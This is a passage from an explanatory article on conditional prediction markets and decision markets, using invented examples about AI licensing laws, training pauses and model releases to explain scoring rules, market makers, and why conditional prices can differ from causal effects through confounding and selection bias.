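# Conditional markets and decision markets for evaluating AI interventions

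## What is a conditional market, and how would one judge an AI intervention?

In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome, such as a war or a company's share price, and their bets stand only if a stated condition comes true. Otherwise everyone gets their money back. People build these markets mainly to inform decisions. For example, a government considering a policy could compare the forecasts from two markets, one on what will happen if it adopts the policy and one on what will happen if it doesn't.

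Suppose a legislature is debating a law that would require companies to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. The legislators want to know whether the law would prevent serious accidents, so an exchange opens two markets on whether an official investigation will find, during 2028 or 2029, that an AI system was responsible for a death or for more than $100 million in damage. Bets in the first market stand only if the law is in force by 1 January 2028, and bets in the second stand only if it is not. In this invented example, the price settles at 12 cents on the dollar in the first market and 20 cents in the second. Taken at face value, these prices mean traders put the chance of a serious incident at 12% with the law and 20% without it. A legislator can weigh that difference of 8 percentage points against the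 drawbacks of licensing.

The 8-point gap may be the effect of the law, but the two prices can also differ because the law's passage is evidence about the world. For instance, legislators might have passed it because they had seen something alarming.

An AI laboratory could also use conditional markets for its own choices. Once it has finished a model, it might open three markets on the same incident question: one conditional on a full release this quarter, one on a release to a few vetted customers, and one on no release. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each available action.

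### Event contracts and their prices

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance values the contract at 30 cents, so she expects to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. Traders who think the current price is wrong therefore push it towards their own estimate, and observers read the price where buying and selling balance as the crowd's probability.

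That reading is an approximation. Theory does not guarantee that the price equals the average belief of the traders, and in practice prices drift from observed frequencies in regular ways. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. If prices are well calibrated, contracts trading at 70 cents pay out about 70% of the time. Le fitted the equation

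logit(true frequency) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Prices match frequencies when a is 0 and b is 1, and are too close to 50% when b is above 1. For political contracts on Kalshi, b was 1.83 in trades made between two days and a month before closing, so a price of 70 cents a week before closing corresponded to a chance of about 83%. In trades made more than a month before closing, b was 1.73.

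A licensing law is political and its consequences lie years away, so that last figure is the relevant one to apply to the invented prices. Using the slope alone, 12 cents becomes about 3% and 20 cents about 8%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 5, while the ratio between the two risks grows from less than two to nearly three. Le measured ordinary contracts, not conditional ones, so this calculation is an illustration and not a correction to apply. But if the same distortion affects both prices, it changes the gap between them without changing which is higher, so a legislator has more reason to trust the order than the size of the gap.

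### Two ways to build the market

The simpler construction is the refunded bet, or called-off bet. A trader who thinks 12 cents is too low buys 100 contracts in the with-law market for $12. If the law is in force, she receives $100 if an incident occurs and loses her $12 if none does. If there is no law, the exchange cancels the trade and returns the $12.

Write A for the action (the law), O for the outcome (an incident) and p for the price. The refund adds nothing to her profit or loss, so her expected profit per contract is

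P(A) × [P(O | A) − p],

where P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the action. The expression is zero exactly when p equals P(O | A), which is why people read the price in such a market as a conditional probability. The chance that the law passes scales the profit up or down but leaves the break-even price where it was. A trader who thinks the law is nearly hopeless can still tell whether 12 cents is too low. She just has little to gain from saying so.

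The economist Robin Hanson, in *Policy Markets*, a short web page from April 1996, described a second construction that needs no refunds. The exchange issues four linked shares, one for each combination of action and outcome, and each share pays $1 in its own case and nothing in the others. Exactly one of the four must pay, so the exchange can sell a complete set for $1 without any risk. These prices fit the licensing example:

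| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 cents | 22 cents | 25 cents |
| No law | 15 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |

The totals on the right give the market's probability that the law passes, 25%, and that it does not. The conditional probabilities follow from the definition

P(O | A) = P(O and A) / P(A).

This gives 3/25, or 12%, with the law and 15/75, or 20%, without it. Traders can also exchange the shares directly for one another. Someone who swaps a "law and incident" share for 0.12 of a bundle that pays $1 if the law passes has traded at a conditional price of 12%.

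Buying the 3-cent share alone is a different bet from the refunded one, because the buyer also loses if the law fails. To copy the refunded bet she needs some insurance. She buys 100 "law and incident" shares for $3, then 12 of each of the two no-law shares, which cost 12 × 75 cents, or $9. Her total outlay is $12, as before, and so is her return in every case:

| | Refunded bet: 100 contracts at 12 cents | 100 "law and incident" shares alone | Those 100 shares plus 12 of each no-law share |
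|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $12 | $3 | $12 |
| Received if law, incident | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Received if law, no incident | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Received if no law, incident | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Received if no law, no incident | $12 | $0 | $12 |

Refundable bets and linked shares can produce the same bet, but they differ when a trader wants to leave early. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on the forecasting site Manifold, gives the example of a trader who buys 100 contracts at 50 cents and sells them at 75, for a profit of €25. With refundable bets, the platform cannot let her withdraw that profit, because it may yet have to undo both trades. With linked shares, she recovers all her money and keeps a holding that pays €25 if the action goes ahead, which she can sell to anyone at once. The drawback is that linked shares openly show the market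 odds of the decision, and the post does not settle whether this would drive traders away from the markets on unlikely options.

A share that pays only when two things both happen resembles a parlay, a sports bet that wins only if every part of it wins, and parlay prices have a poor record as estimates of probability. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found that Kalshi's combined bets on separate games cost more than the prices of their parts implied, and that the excess grew with the number of parts. If both law shares were marked up by the same proportion, the markup would cancel out of the fraction 3/25. If the markup fell mostly on "law and incident", the more dramatic outcome, the law would look worse than traders believed it to be.

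Both constructions also work for numerical outcomes. *Predicting Decisions and Their Effects*, a blog post on the same refund design, describes one market that predicts a company's share price if it builds a factory and another that predicts the price if it does not. Similarly, a contract could pay one cent for each AI incident that a regulator records in a year, and its price in cents would estimate the expected number of incidents.

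### Scoring rules and market makers

Every trade needs someone on the other side, and for an obscure question there may be no one. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. No sensible person will bet against her, so the price in an ordinary market never reflects what she knows. Hanson's remedy builds on an older way of paying single experts.

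A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she stated and what then happened. The rule is proper if she maximizes her expected payment by stating the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if every other answer lowers her expected payment. For example, the logarithmic rule pays a + b ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, and a and b are constants the payer chooses.

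A scoring rule works for one expert, but a sponsor who uses it with ten gets ten different forecasts. Hanson's market scoring rule has the experts share a single forecast, which anyone may change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes the logarithmic version, in which a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p). This amount is negative if she lowered that probability.

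Suppose b is $100, the with-law forecast stands at 12% and a security researcher believes the true figure is 20%. If she moves it to 20% she gains $51.08 should an incident occur and loses $9.53 should none occur. Weighted by her own beliefs that comes to an expected gain of $2.59. If she exaggerates and moves it to 30%, she stands to win $91.63 or lose $22.88, and her expected gain falls to 2 cents. Honesty pays better, provided that she cares only about her average winnings and has no other stake in the result. (In a conditional market she collects or pays only if the law is in force, which shrinks both expectations in the same proportion.)

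In practice, the rule is run by an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and sells shares to anyone who wants them. Traders don't need to see the formula. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that selling shares has a practical advantage, because buyers pay the most they can lose up front and the sponsor never has to collect a debt.

The sponsor knows in advance the most it can lose. Each trader in effect pays off the one before her, so the payments in the middle cancel and the sponsor owes only the difference between the last forecast and the first. In a two-outcome logarithmic market that opens at 50%, the sponsor loses the most when the final trader is certain and right. That loss is b ln(1/0.5), or b ln 2, about 0.69b. If b is $1,000, the sponsor can lose at most $693, however many people trade.

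The same constant also determines the market's liquidity, or how far a given sum moves the price. Moving the forecast from 50% to 60% costs $223 when b is $1,000 and $22 when b is $100. A sponsor who wants a price that a single trader cannot easily move therefore has to risk more money.

One of the two licensing markets will be refunded, so a sponsor who runs both at the same b can lose at most b ln 2 in total. With a single logarithmic market maker over all four linked shares, opening at 25 cents each, the sponsor can lose up to b ln 4, twice as much, in return for a forecast of whether the law will pass.

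### Forecasts, advice and binding rules

An organisation can also get conditional probabilities without a market, by asking a panel of forecasters for the chance of a serious incident if the law is in force and the chance if it is not. These answers are called conditional forecasts. They are quick to collect, and the organisation can ask the forecasters for their reasons. A scoring rule can reward the forecasts, but only for the condition that comes true, as with the refunded bet. Somebody also has to decide how to combine the answers, and a panellist who thinks the median is wrong has no way to profit from correcting it, whereas a trader can profit from correcting a market price.

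Markets also differ in how their prices affect the decision. A market is advisory if the legislature looks at 12% and 20% and then votes as it pleases. It is binding if a fixed rule turns the prices into the decision, for example that the law takes effect whenever the with-law price has averaged at least 3 cents below the without-law price over the final week. Wang and Pfeiffer define a decision market as conditional markets plus a decision rule. The most obvious rule is to always pick the action with the best forecast, but traders who know this can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs.

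### Where the idea came from

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, posted *Policy Markets* on 25 April 1996, when Bill Clinton was up for re-election. His example was a pair of markets on whether the United States would go to war. Bets in one would be cancelled if Clinton lost, and bets in the other if he won. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he says the proposal combined two older ideas, that speculative markets gather information well and that information is most valuable when it bears on a particular decision. Existing markets, such as the Iowa Electronic Markets, let people bet on who would win an election, but Hanson wanted them to bet on what would happen afterwards.

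An article called "Decision Markets" followed in 1999. In slides for a talk that October, also titled *Decision Markets* (1999), Hanson works through four linked shares on gun control and crime. He also matches other choices with outcomes that could settle bets, such as school vouchers with test scores and a change of chief executive with the share price. He already warns, among other things, that a decider who knows more than the traders can distort the prices.

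A year later, Hanson (2000) proposed the most ambitious version in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, a form of government that he named futarchy. Citizens would still elect representatives, who would define and manage a measure of national welfare. Any proposal that betting markets clearly expected to raise that measure would become law. The measure might start with national income and add much else. Hahn and Tetlock (2006) quote a 2003 version of the paper that includes lifespan, leisure, environmental assets and happiness. The paper, which the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published in 2013 (Hanson, 2013), also has more modest proposals, such as purely advisory markets or markets that could only veto a bill.

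Futarchy does not prescribe what a country should want. Hanson says in his short manifesto *Futarchy* that the system could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters asked for and what speculators thought would deliver it. Applied to AI, voters or their representatives would decide how much weight to give accidents compared with, say, faster drug discovery, and traders would bet on which rules served those priorities.

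### The case for it

Hanson's manifesto complains that governments often adopt policies that well-informed people already knew to be bad, because that knowledge did not reach the decision. The same complaint seems to apply to AI policy. Knowledge relevant to the licensing question is scattered among engineers who know how often safeguards fail, insurers who see claims, lawyers who can guess how firms would evade the rule, and officials who know whether the licensing office could hire staff. No committee includes all of them, and several have employers who would prefer that they kept quiet. A market is open to any of them, regardless of credentials or media skills.

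A market also penalises error. A lobbyist who tells a hearing that licensing would be useless, or that it would prevent disaster, loses no money if he is wrong. If he trades to move a market price to match his testimony, anyone who knows better can expect to profit at his expense. *Policy Markets* challenges critics of a price to "Put up or shut up". People who overrate their own judgement lose money and, according to Hanson, eventually stop trading.

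Hanson said in a 2014 conversation that conditional predictions are more obviously useful than unconditional ones because they help people choose, according to notes by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2014). In the licensing example, the unconditional chance of a serious incident is 18% (the sum of the 3-cent and 15-cent shares), which might worry a legislator but wouldn't help them decide how to vote.

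Hanson's 2003 paper collects often-cited evidence that markets gather information well. In 451 of 596 comparisons on American presidential elections, the Iowa market came closer to the result than the major opinion polls of the same date. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in six cases out of eight, even though the official forecasters worked later and had seen the market prices. Eight cases are not many, and the 596 comparisons come from a handful of elections, but these markets were small and cheap, and they beat serious forecasts.

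All of these bets were on events whose outcomes would soon be publicly known, whatever anyone decided. A pair of conditional markets can't be tested as completely. If the licensing law passes, events will settle the bets made at 12 cents, the exchange will refund the bets made at 20 cents, and no one will find out whether 20 was right. The legislature was interested in the difference between the two prices, but no contract pays out on that difference.

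## Why can a conditional price differ from the effect of the action?

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, uses vitamin D to explain why it is a mistake to read conditional prices as advice. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, so a life insurer that learns a customer's level is high should greatly lower its estimate of her risk. But a customer deciding whether to take supplements should expect a much smaller reduction, because people with high levels also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, and supplements don't change those things. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself may reduce deaths a little.

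Bets in a conditional market stand if the condition comes true, whatever made it come true, so traders have to consider what else is probably going on in a world where it does. But a legislator deciding whether to impose a pause on AI training wants to know what the pause itself would change.

Statisticians write the two quantities differently. With A for the action and Y for the outcome (O in the earlier formulas), P(Y | A) is the probability of Y among the cases where A happens. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y if somebody steps in and makes A happen, leaving everything that came before A as it was. The causal effect of A is

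P(Y | do(A)) − P(Y | do(not A)).

A pair of conditional markets gives P(Y | A) and P(Y | not A). In an advisory market, officials decide for their own reasons, so the gap between the two prices may not equal the causal effect, or even have the same sign.

### A pause that looks dangerous

In an invented example, a legislature is considering a pause on training frontier models. Traders think there is a 30% chance that the world is dangerous, meaning that current models share a flaw that makes serious incidents likely, and a 70% chance that it is benign. The legislators will hear more evidence before they vote, so they are more likely to adopt the pause if the world is dangerous. The pause reduces the risk of an incident in both worlds.

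| | Dangerous world | Benign world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the legislature adopts a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of an incident without a pause | 40% | 5% |
| Risk of an incident with a pause | 30% | 4% |

Of 10,000 imagined copies of this situation, 3,000 are dangerous and 7,000 are benign. The first two rows below show what happens when the legislature decides for itself whether to pause, and the last two show what would happen if someone imposed a pause in every copy or blocked it in every copy.

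| | Dangerous copies | Benign copies | All copies | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature pauses | 540 incidents in 1,800 | 28 in 700 | 568 in 2,500 | 22.7% |
| Legislature does not pause | 480 in 1,200 | 315 in 6,300 | 795 in 7,500 | 10.6% |
| Pause imposed everywhere | 900 in 3,000 | 280 in 7,000 | 1,180 in 10,000 | 11.8% |
| Pause blocked everywhere | 1,200 in 3,000 | 350 in 7,000 | 1,550 in 10,000 | 15.5% |

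Well-informed traders would set the conditional prices at about 23 cents with a pause and 11 cents without one. A legislator who read these prices as the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing more than doubles the risk, but imposing a pause would reduce it from 15.5% to 11.8%.

The 12.1-point gap is misleading because 72% of the copies with a pause are dangerous, compared with 16% of those without. If the legislature had not paused in those 2,500 copies, their incident rate would have been 30.2%, which is 19.6 percentage points higher than the rate in the other copies. The pause lowered it by 7.5 points, leaving the gap of 12.1.

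None of the traders has made a mistake. Someone who sold the with-pause contract at 12 cents, because the risk under an imposed pause is 11.8%, would lose money on average, since the contract pays out 23% of the time. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026), an essay mainly about binding markets, likewise argues that traders who know whether an action is harmful or helpful still lose money if they price only its causal effect, because the contract's value depends on how often the outcome occurs when the action is actually taken.

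This also means that a good track record can't show that conditional prices reflect the effect of the action. Over many such cases, contracts priced at 23 cents would pay out 23% of the time, so they would pass a calibration check. The distortion that Le measured on Kalshi pushes prices towards 50% but doesn't change which of two prices is higher, whereas here the wrong one is higher. The order can be wrong even without an extreme difference in the legislature's behaviour. If it adopted a pause in only 20% of dangerous cases instead of 60%, the prices would be 16.0% and 14.7%, still in the wrong order. With the other numbers unchanged, the order is right only if the chance of a pause in the dangerous world is below about 17%, compared with 10% in the benign one.

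### A common cause

In the pause example, the state of the world is a confounder because it influences both the vote and the number of incidents. The confounder could easily be a public event. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system disables a hospital network for a day, and investigators find that other companies' models have the same weakness. The news makes a licensing law more likely, but it also means that worse incidents are probably coming whether or not the law passes. Traders who price the with-law market in 2026 don't know whether this event will happen, but they know that it happens in many of the scenarios where the law passes.

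*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the general problem with an election story. American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the story assumes that the election result doesn't affect whether an attack happens in any of them.

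| State | Kim Jong-un | Election winner | Attack, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays in power | Clinton | yes |
| 2 | stays in power | Clinton | no |
| 3 | stays in power | Bush | yes |
| 4 | stays in power | Bush | no |
| 5 | overthrown | Clinton | no |
| 6 | overthrown | Bush | no |
| 7 | overthrown | Bush | no |

If someone intervened to make Clinton president, an attack would follow in two of the seven possible states of the world. The same is true for Bush, so both do-probabilities are 2/7. But Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional probabilities are therefore 1/3 and 1/4, and voters who trusted the market would choose Bush even though electing him would not make an attack less likely than electing Clinton. The confounder is whether Kim is still in power, which he is in two of Clinton's three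 states and two of Bush's four.

A commenter objected that Kim's fall could only affect the election if it came first, and that anyone who already knew his fate would find the same risk under both candidates (one half if he had survived, zero if not). Anders_H replied that traders set the price today, before the confounding event, and that the decision and then the outcome come after it. Today's traders therefore have to bet without knowing whether Kim will fall, which voters will know when they decide.

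Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. Careful AI companies might support a licensing law because it would cost them little, and their support might get it passed. The law would then tend to pass in worlds that were already safer, and the invented prices of 12% with the law and 20% without it could appear even if the law did nothing.

### Reverse causation

Sometimes the outcome causes the action. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a carbon emissions treaty that has no effect. If emissions rise, the climate changes in frightening ways and voters demand the treaty. Traders will then rightly think that emissions are more likely to have risen if the treaty is adopted than if it isn't.

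AI legislation is exposed to the same problem, since lawmakers often act after something has gone wrong. Suppose that a useless licensing law has a 50% chance of passing if a serious incident happens in 2028 or 2029 and a 10% chance otherwise, and that the chance of an incident is 20%. If a market's condition is that the law is in force by the end of 2029, then

P(Y | A) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%.

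Without the law the figure is 12%, so a law that changes nothing would appear to more than quadruple the risk. The licensing markets described earlier avoid this problem because their condition is a law in force by 1 January 2028 and they count only incidents after that date.

### What the decision maker knows

A decision can also reveal facts that the decision maker has kept private. *Predicting Decisions and Their Effects* gives an early political example. In May of the year before the paper appeared, market prices implied that Hillary Clinton had a better than 70% chance of winning the presidency if the Democrats nominated her. That might have meant that she was a strong candidate, or that Democrats would risk nominating a weak one only if the economy and everything else already favoured them.

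A laboratory that has finished a model might ask traders for the risk of a serious incident if it releases the model this quarter. Traders think there is an 80% chance that the model is sound, with a 2% risk if released, and a 20% chance that it has a serious fault, with a 30% risk if released. Given these beliefs, the average risk from releasing it is 7.6%. But traders also believe that the laboratory's private tests will find any fault, and that it will release the model only if the tests go well. The fair price in the release market is therefore 2 cents, because they expect only a sound model to be released.

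That price is accurate for the releases the laboratory would choose to make. It is far too low for a director who wants to overrule the safety team after a failed test, when the risk is 30%. She could cite the 2-cent price, and nobody could refute her with a trade, because everyone expects a refund if the tests have failed.

Screening of this kind can make a market nearly useless. Dynomight discusses a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander to have people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the commenter's appeal. Suppose an assistant forwards only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. Traders who know this will price every appeal at 80% or more, including those that look hopeless, because an appeal that looks hopeless but reaches Alexander must be better than it looks. Release committees and internal safety reviews could have the same effect on markets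 about AI models.

What a decision reveals may be a temperament instead of a test result. In 2022 a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets put the overall chance of nuclear use at 6% and the chance of a no-fly zone at 5%. From these numbers Dynomight worked out the missing half of the pair:

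(0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95 = 5.4%.

Nuclear use was thus more than three times as likely with a no-fly zone as without one. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, that NATO and Russian aircraft would clash and the conflict escalate, is probably right. But the same prices could arise if the no-fly zone were harmless in itself and simply showed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had realised, and so more likely to send tanks as well. An AI company that pauses training may likewise turn out to be more cautious than outsiders had assumed, with better security and more thorough testing. In a market on its incident rate, some of the benefits of that caution would then look like effects of the pause.

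### Hanson's chief executive

Hanson had already warned about well-informed deciders in his 1999 slides. He accepts that the problem exists and calls it decision selection bias, but he disagrees about how much it matters.

In the blog post *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson charts the share value of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. One axis shows the value if she goes and the other the value if she stays. Speculators know only that the true pair of values lies somewhere inside an oval, with every point equally likely, but the board will know the exact point when it decides. Speculators therefore set the price conditional on dismissal by averaging over only the part of the oval where the board would dismiss her, and the price conditional on keeping her by averaging over the part where it would keep her. These two averages give what Hanson calls the "apparent center" of the oval.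 In his chart, the shares are worth more at that point if she stays, although at the true centre they are worth more if she goes.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the company is weak, in which case its shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses the chief executive and $90 if it keeps her. There is a 30% chance that the company is strong, in which case they will be worth $120 if the board dismisses her and $125 if it keeps her. On average dismissal is better, at $106 against $100.50. But a board that knows whether the company is weak or strong will dismiss her only if it is weak, so speculators will price the shares at $100 conditional on dismissal and $125 conditional on keeping her. A board that knows this much doesn't need the market, but shareholders who can see only the prices would think dismissal much worse than keeping her.

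Hanson says he designed the chart as a worst case, with a board that knows the exact truth and an especially unhelpful correlation between the two values. He then redraws it with many other correlations and concludes that the problem is "rare overall".

He reached that conclusion by surveying possible shapes of an oval, but real decisions need not be spread evenly across those shapes. Legislators who consider a pause or a licensing law are likely responding to the level of danger, which is what the outcome measure tracks. In the pause example, a fairly mild response was enough to reverse the prices. The bias may well be rare among company decisions in general but common among laws that governments adopt when they are frightened.

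There is little direct evidence either way. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes one real case. In the mid-2000s, the car maker Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like particular features if the company tested them in market research. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts at low and middling prices were heavily overpriced, and that features trading below their opening price never reached the required level of interest. The essay suggests that selection bias was probably the cause, because employees may have reasoned that if managers bothered to test a feature, it must have some merit.

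This is weak support. Selection bias makes a price misleading about the effect of an action, but the price should still match what happens when the condition comes true, so overpricing in markets that had settled would point to some other fault. The economists also learned that Ford had never shown some of these features to customers and may have cancelled the bets on them instead of paying zero, in which case some of the apparent failures were refunds.

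### Do conditional markets follow evidential decision theory?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should care about the effects of an action or about what the action indicates. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up causal decision theory with the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect". Under evidential decision theory, an agent should instead choose the action with the best expected outcome, given that she takes it.

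Causal and evidential decision theory lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A highly reliable predictor has placed two boxes in front of a player. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box because players who do so nearly always get $1 million.

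In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, and used Newcomb's problem to show it. If traders bet on a player's winnings, the price conditional on taking one box will be close to $1 million and the price conditional on taking both will be close to $1,000, so a player who follows the prices takes one box. As in the pause example, traders are estimating P(Y | A).

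*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a related result about learning. An agent who repeats whatever has gone best before ends up following that theory. A legislature that judged pauses by the markets that had paid out would learn this way. It would see that incidents followed pauses more often than they followed decisions not to pause, and would stop pausing.

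Dynomight argues against conditional prices using statistics rather than this philosophical dispute, and lists Oesterheld's post among earlier discussions of "the same (similar?) point". Dynomight is right to doubt that the points are the same, because people can agree that vitamin D levels are a poor guide to the benefits of vitamin D pills without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

Calling the conditional prices "evidential" also makes them look more defensible than they are. In the pause example, even a legislator who is a convinced evidential decision theorist would have no more use for 22.7% and 10.6% than her causal colleagues do. If she has seen proof that the world is dangerous, she compares a 30% risk with a pause to a 40% risk without one, and votes for the pause. If she has seen nothing that traders haven't, she learns nothing about the danger from her own vote, so she compares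 11.8% with 15.5% and votes the same way. The conditional prices are right for an outsider who hears whether the legislature has paused and has to guess why. The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory matters only when an action is still evidence of something the agent cannot learn by examining her own evidence and motives, as with the predictor's boxes.

In the comments on the 2025 essay, Dynomight asked Hanson whether he was claiming that prices converge on the causal quantity. Hanson replied that traders and decision makers should use the same conditional, but he declined to say which. That works if the decision maker and the traders have the same information, which they often don't in an advisory market.

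### When the two quantities agree

The conditional and causal probabilities are equal if, given everything the traders know, the decision is unrelated to how things would turn out under each option. Dynomight expresses this requirement as a causal diagram in which no arrows lead from the outcome to the action and no third variable has arrows to both. In the pause example, the probabilities would match if the legislature were equally likely to pause in either world. If that chance were 25%, the prices would be 11.8% and 15.5%, the same as the true causal figures.

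The prices would also be right if traders knew as much as the legislators. Once everybody knows that the world is dangerous, the pair trades at 30% and 40%, and the gap is the effect of the pause in that world. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says the harm arises when traders set a price, information then arrives, and the decision depends on that information. He recommends announcing the time of the decision just before it is made and letting people with inside knowledge trade.

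This account covers all three sources of the gap. A warning incident, a harm that triggers a law and a private test result are all facts that influence the decision but are not reflected in the price. The account fits a leader's temperament less well. An aggressive or cautious leader may not think of her character as information, and her advisers may not know how she will behave until she acts.

Some AI decisions come close to meeting the requirement. For instance, a court might strike down a licensing law because the legislature missed a procedural deadline, which would have little to do with how dangerous AI models are. A decision made by random draw would meet the requirement by design. But most decisions that anyone would want a market for depend on how dangerous people think the models are.

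### Early dates and extra conditions

Setting an early date for the condition is the simplest way to prevent the outcome from causing it. If traders forecast a company's share price in two years, conditional on the chief executive losing her job next month, a fall in the price during the second year cannot have caused the dismissal. Likewise, if a licensing law must be in force before the period in which incidents count, those incidents cannot have caused the law to pass.

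Setting an early date for the action doesn't remove common causes or hidden motives. Dynomight imagines a terrible chief executive whose company has a new billionaire owner. He is rumoured to hate her so much that he would wreck the business out of spite. If she loses her job next month, traders will take the rumour more seriously and expect the shares to fall, even though replacing her would by itself help the company. Similarly, legislators who pass a law in 2027 because of near misses that year are responding to danger, even if no incident that counts towards the market's outcome has happened yet.

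Reading the prices late does help. Traders pricing the licensing law in December 2027 know nearly everything that will influence whether it is in force on 1 January, except what officials are keeping private. In 2026 they might have had to allow for a year and a half of surprises.

An early cutoff date also changes what the two markets compare. Bets in the without-law market stand if there is no law on 1 January 2028, even if the legislature passes one that March. The markets therefore compare an early law with a later law or none. If a later law would have much of the same effect, the gap between the two prices will understate what licensing achieves.

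Another remedy is to control for the confounder by adding it to the condition. In the pause example an exchange could open four conditional markets, with and without a pause in each of the two worlds, and a fifth on whether the world is dangerous. Write D for a dangerous world and B for a benign one. The standard adjustment is then

P(Y | do(A)) = P(Y | A, D) × P(D) + P(Y | A, B) × P(B).

This gives 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.7 = 11.8%, the correct answer. The formula must weight the prices by the overall chance of danger (30%), not the chance of danger given that the legislature has paused (72%). The same formula gives 2/7 for both candidates in the election example.

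Running a separate market for each combination of confounder values and options works only if the list of confounders is complete, and Anders_H doubts that this is practical. Each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets. Ten confounders and two options would require 2,048 markets, and all but one would end in refunds. A commenter pointed out that much less information may be enough when few of the variables influence one another, though he wasn't sure how to put the right questions to a market. Experts may also disagree about what the confounders are, or change their minds while the contracts are still running.

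Conditioning on the wrong variable can also distort the estimate. If a pause works by delaying the next generation of models, a market that conditions on whether that generation has appeared will hide the benefit, because it compares cases with the same delay. Dynomight dislikes control conditions for reasons like this. The controls have to include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and leave out anything the decision changes.

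A further difficulty for AI is that an exchange cannot pay out on whether the world is "dangerous". It needs something a referee can check, such as whether a regulator reported a certain kind of failure in 2027. Such a report is only a rough sign of the underlying danger, and legislators may also have seen classified briefings or unpublished test results. Among cases that look alike to the referee, legislators would still be more likely to pause in the dangerous ones.

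## Does the problem disappear if the market makes the decision?

In the pause example, prices were misleading because the legislators heard evidence that traders didn't have. One natural response is to remove the legislators' discretion. Suppose the legislature commits to a binding rule under which an official reads the two prices at noon on a set day, and the pause takes effect if the with-pause price is lower. No later briefing can influence the decision, so traders would learn nothing about the danger from news of the pause that the noon prices didn't already reflect. If traders still put the chance of a dangerous world at 30%, they should set the prices at the true causal figures of 11.8 cents with a pause and 15.5 cents without one, and the pause goes ahead.

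Hanson recommends this approach in *Decision Selection Bias*. In symbols, a binding rule guarantees that

P(Y | A, final prices) = P(Y | do(A), final prices),

because nothing except the final prices determines A.

The problem remains because someone who trades a week before the deadline doesn't know the final prices. Those prices will depend on what other traders know or discover by then, and some of that will concern the outcome she is betting on. For her, the decision still carries information about the world, as it did when well-informed legislators made it. A commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* noticed the same problem, writing that if the market chooses, everyone will bet on the assumption that its price ends up high, which is "obviously quite distortionary".

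### Dynomight's coins

Dynomight's 2025 essay introduces this objection with a bent coin. A buyer thinks the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, so she will pay about 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads. The seller then changes the terms so that, after she pays, he will scan the coin with a laser and have a supercomputer simulate millions of flips. If more than half of the simulated flips land heads, he flips the real coin and the bet stands. If not, he refunds her money.

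The contract is now worth at least 50 cents to her, although she has learned nothing about the coin. Her 40% was an average over coins that might be bent in different ways. Suppose she thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads. With the 20% coin she gets a refund, so her bet stands only with the 60% coin, and she breaks even at 60 cents. Dynomight's formula gives her expected return if she pays 50 cents, where b is the coin's true chance of heads:

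E[max(b, 0.50)] = 0.50 + E[max(b − 0.50, 0)].

In this case the return is 55 cents, because half the time she gets her 50 cents back and half the time she holds a bet worth 60. The last term is never negative, so on average she can't lose by paying 50 cents.

Dynomight then replaces the scanner and the computer with a market. Other people trade similar contracts, and the seller flips the coin only if the price ends above 50 cents. Traders are worse at this than a laser, but if they know anything about the coin, the price is more likely to end above 50 cents for a 60% coin than for a 20% one. If those chances are, say, 70% and 30%, then seven in ten of the coins that the seller flips will be 60% coins. The contract is worth

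0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 cents,

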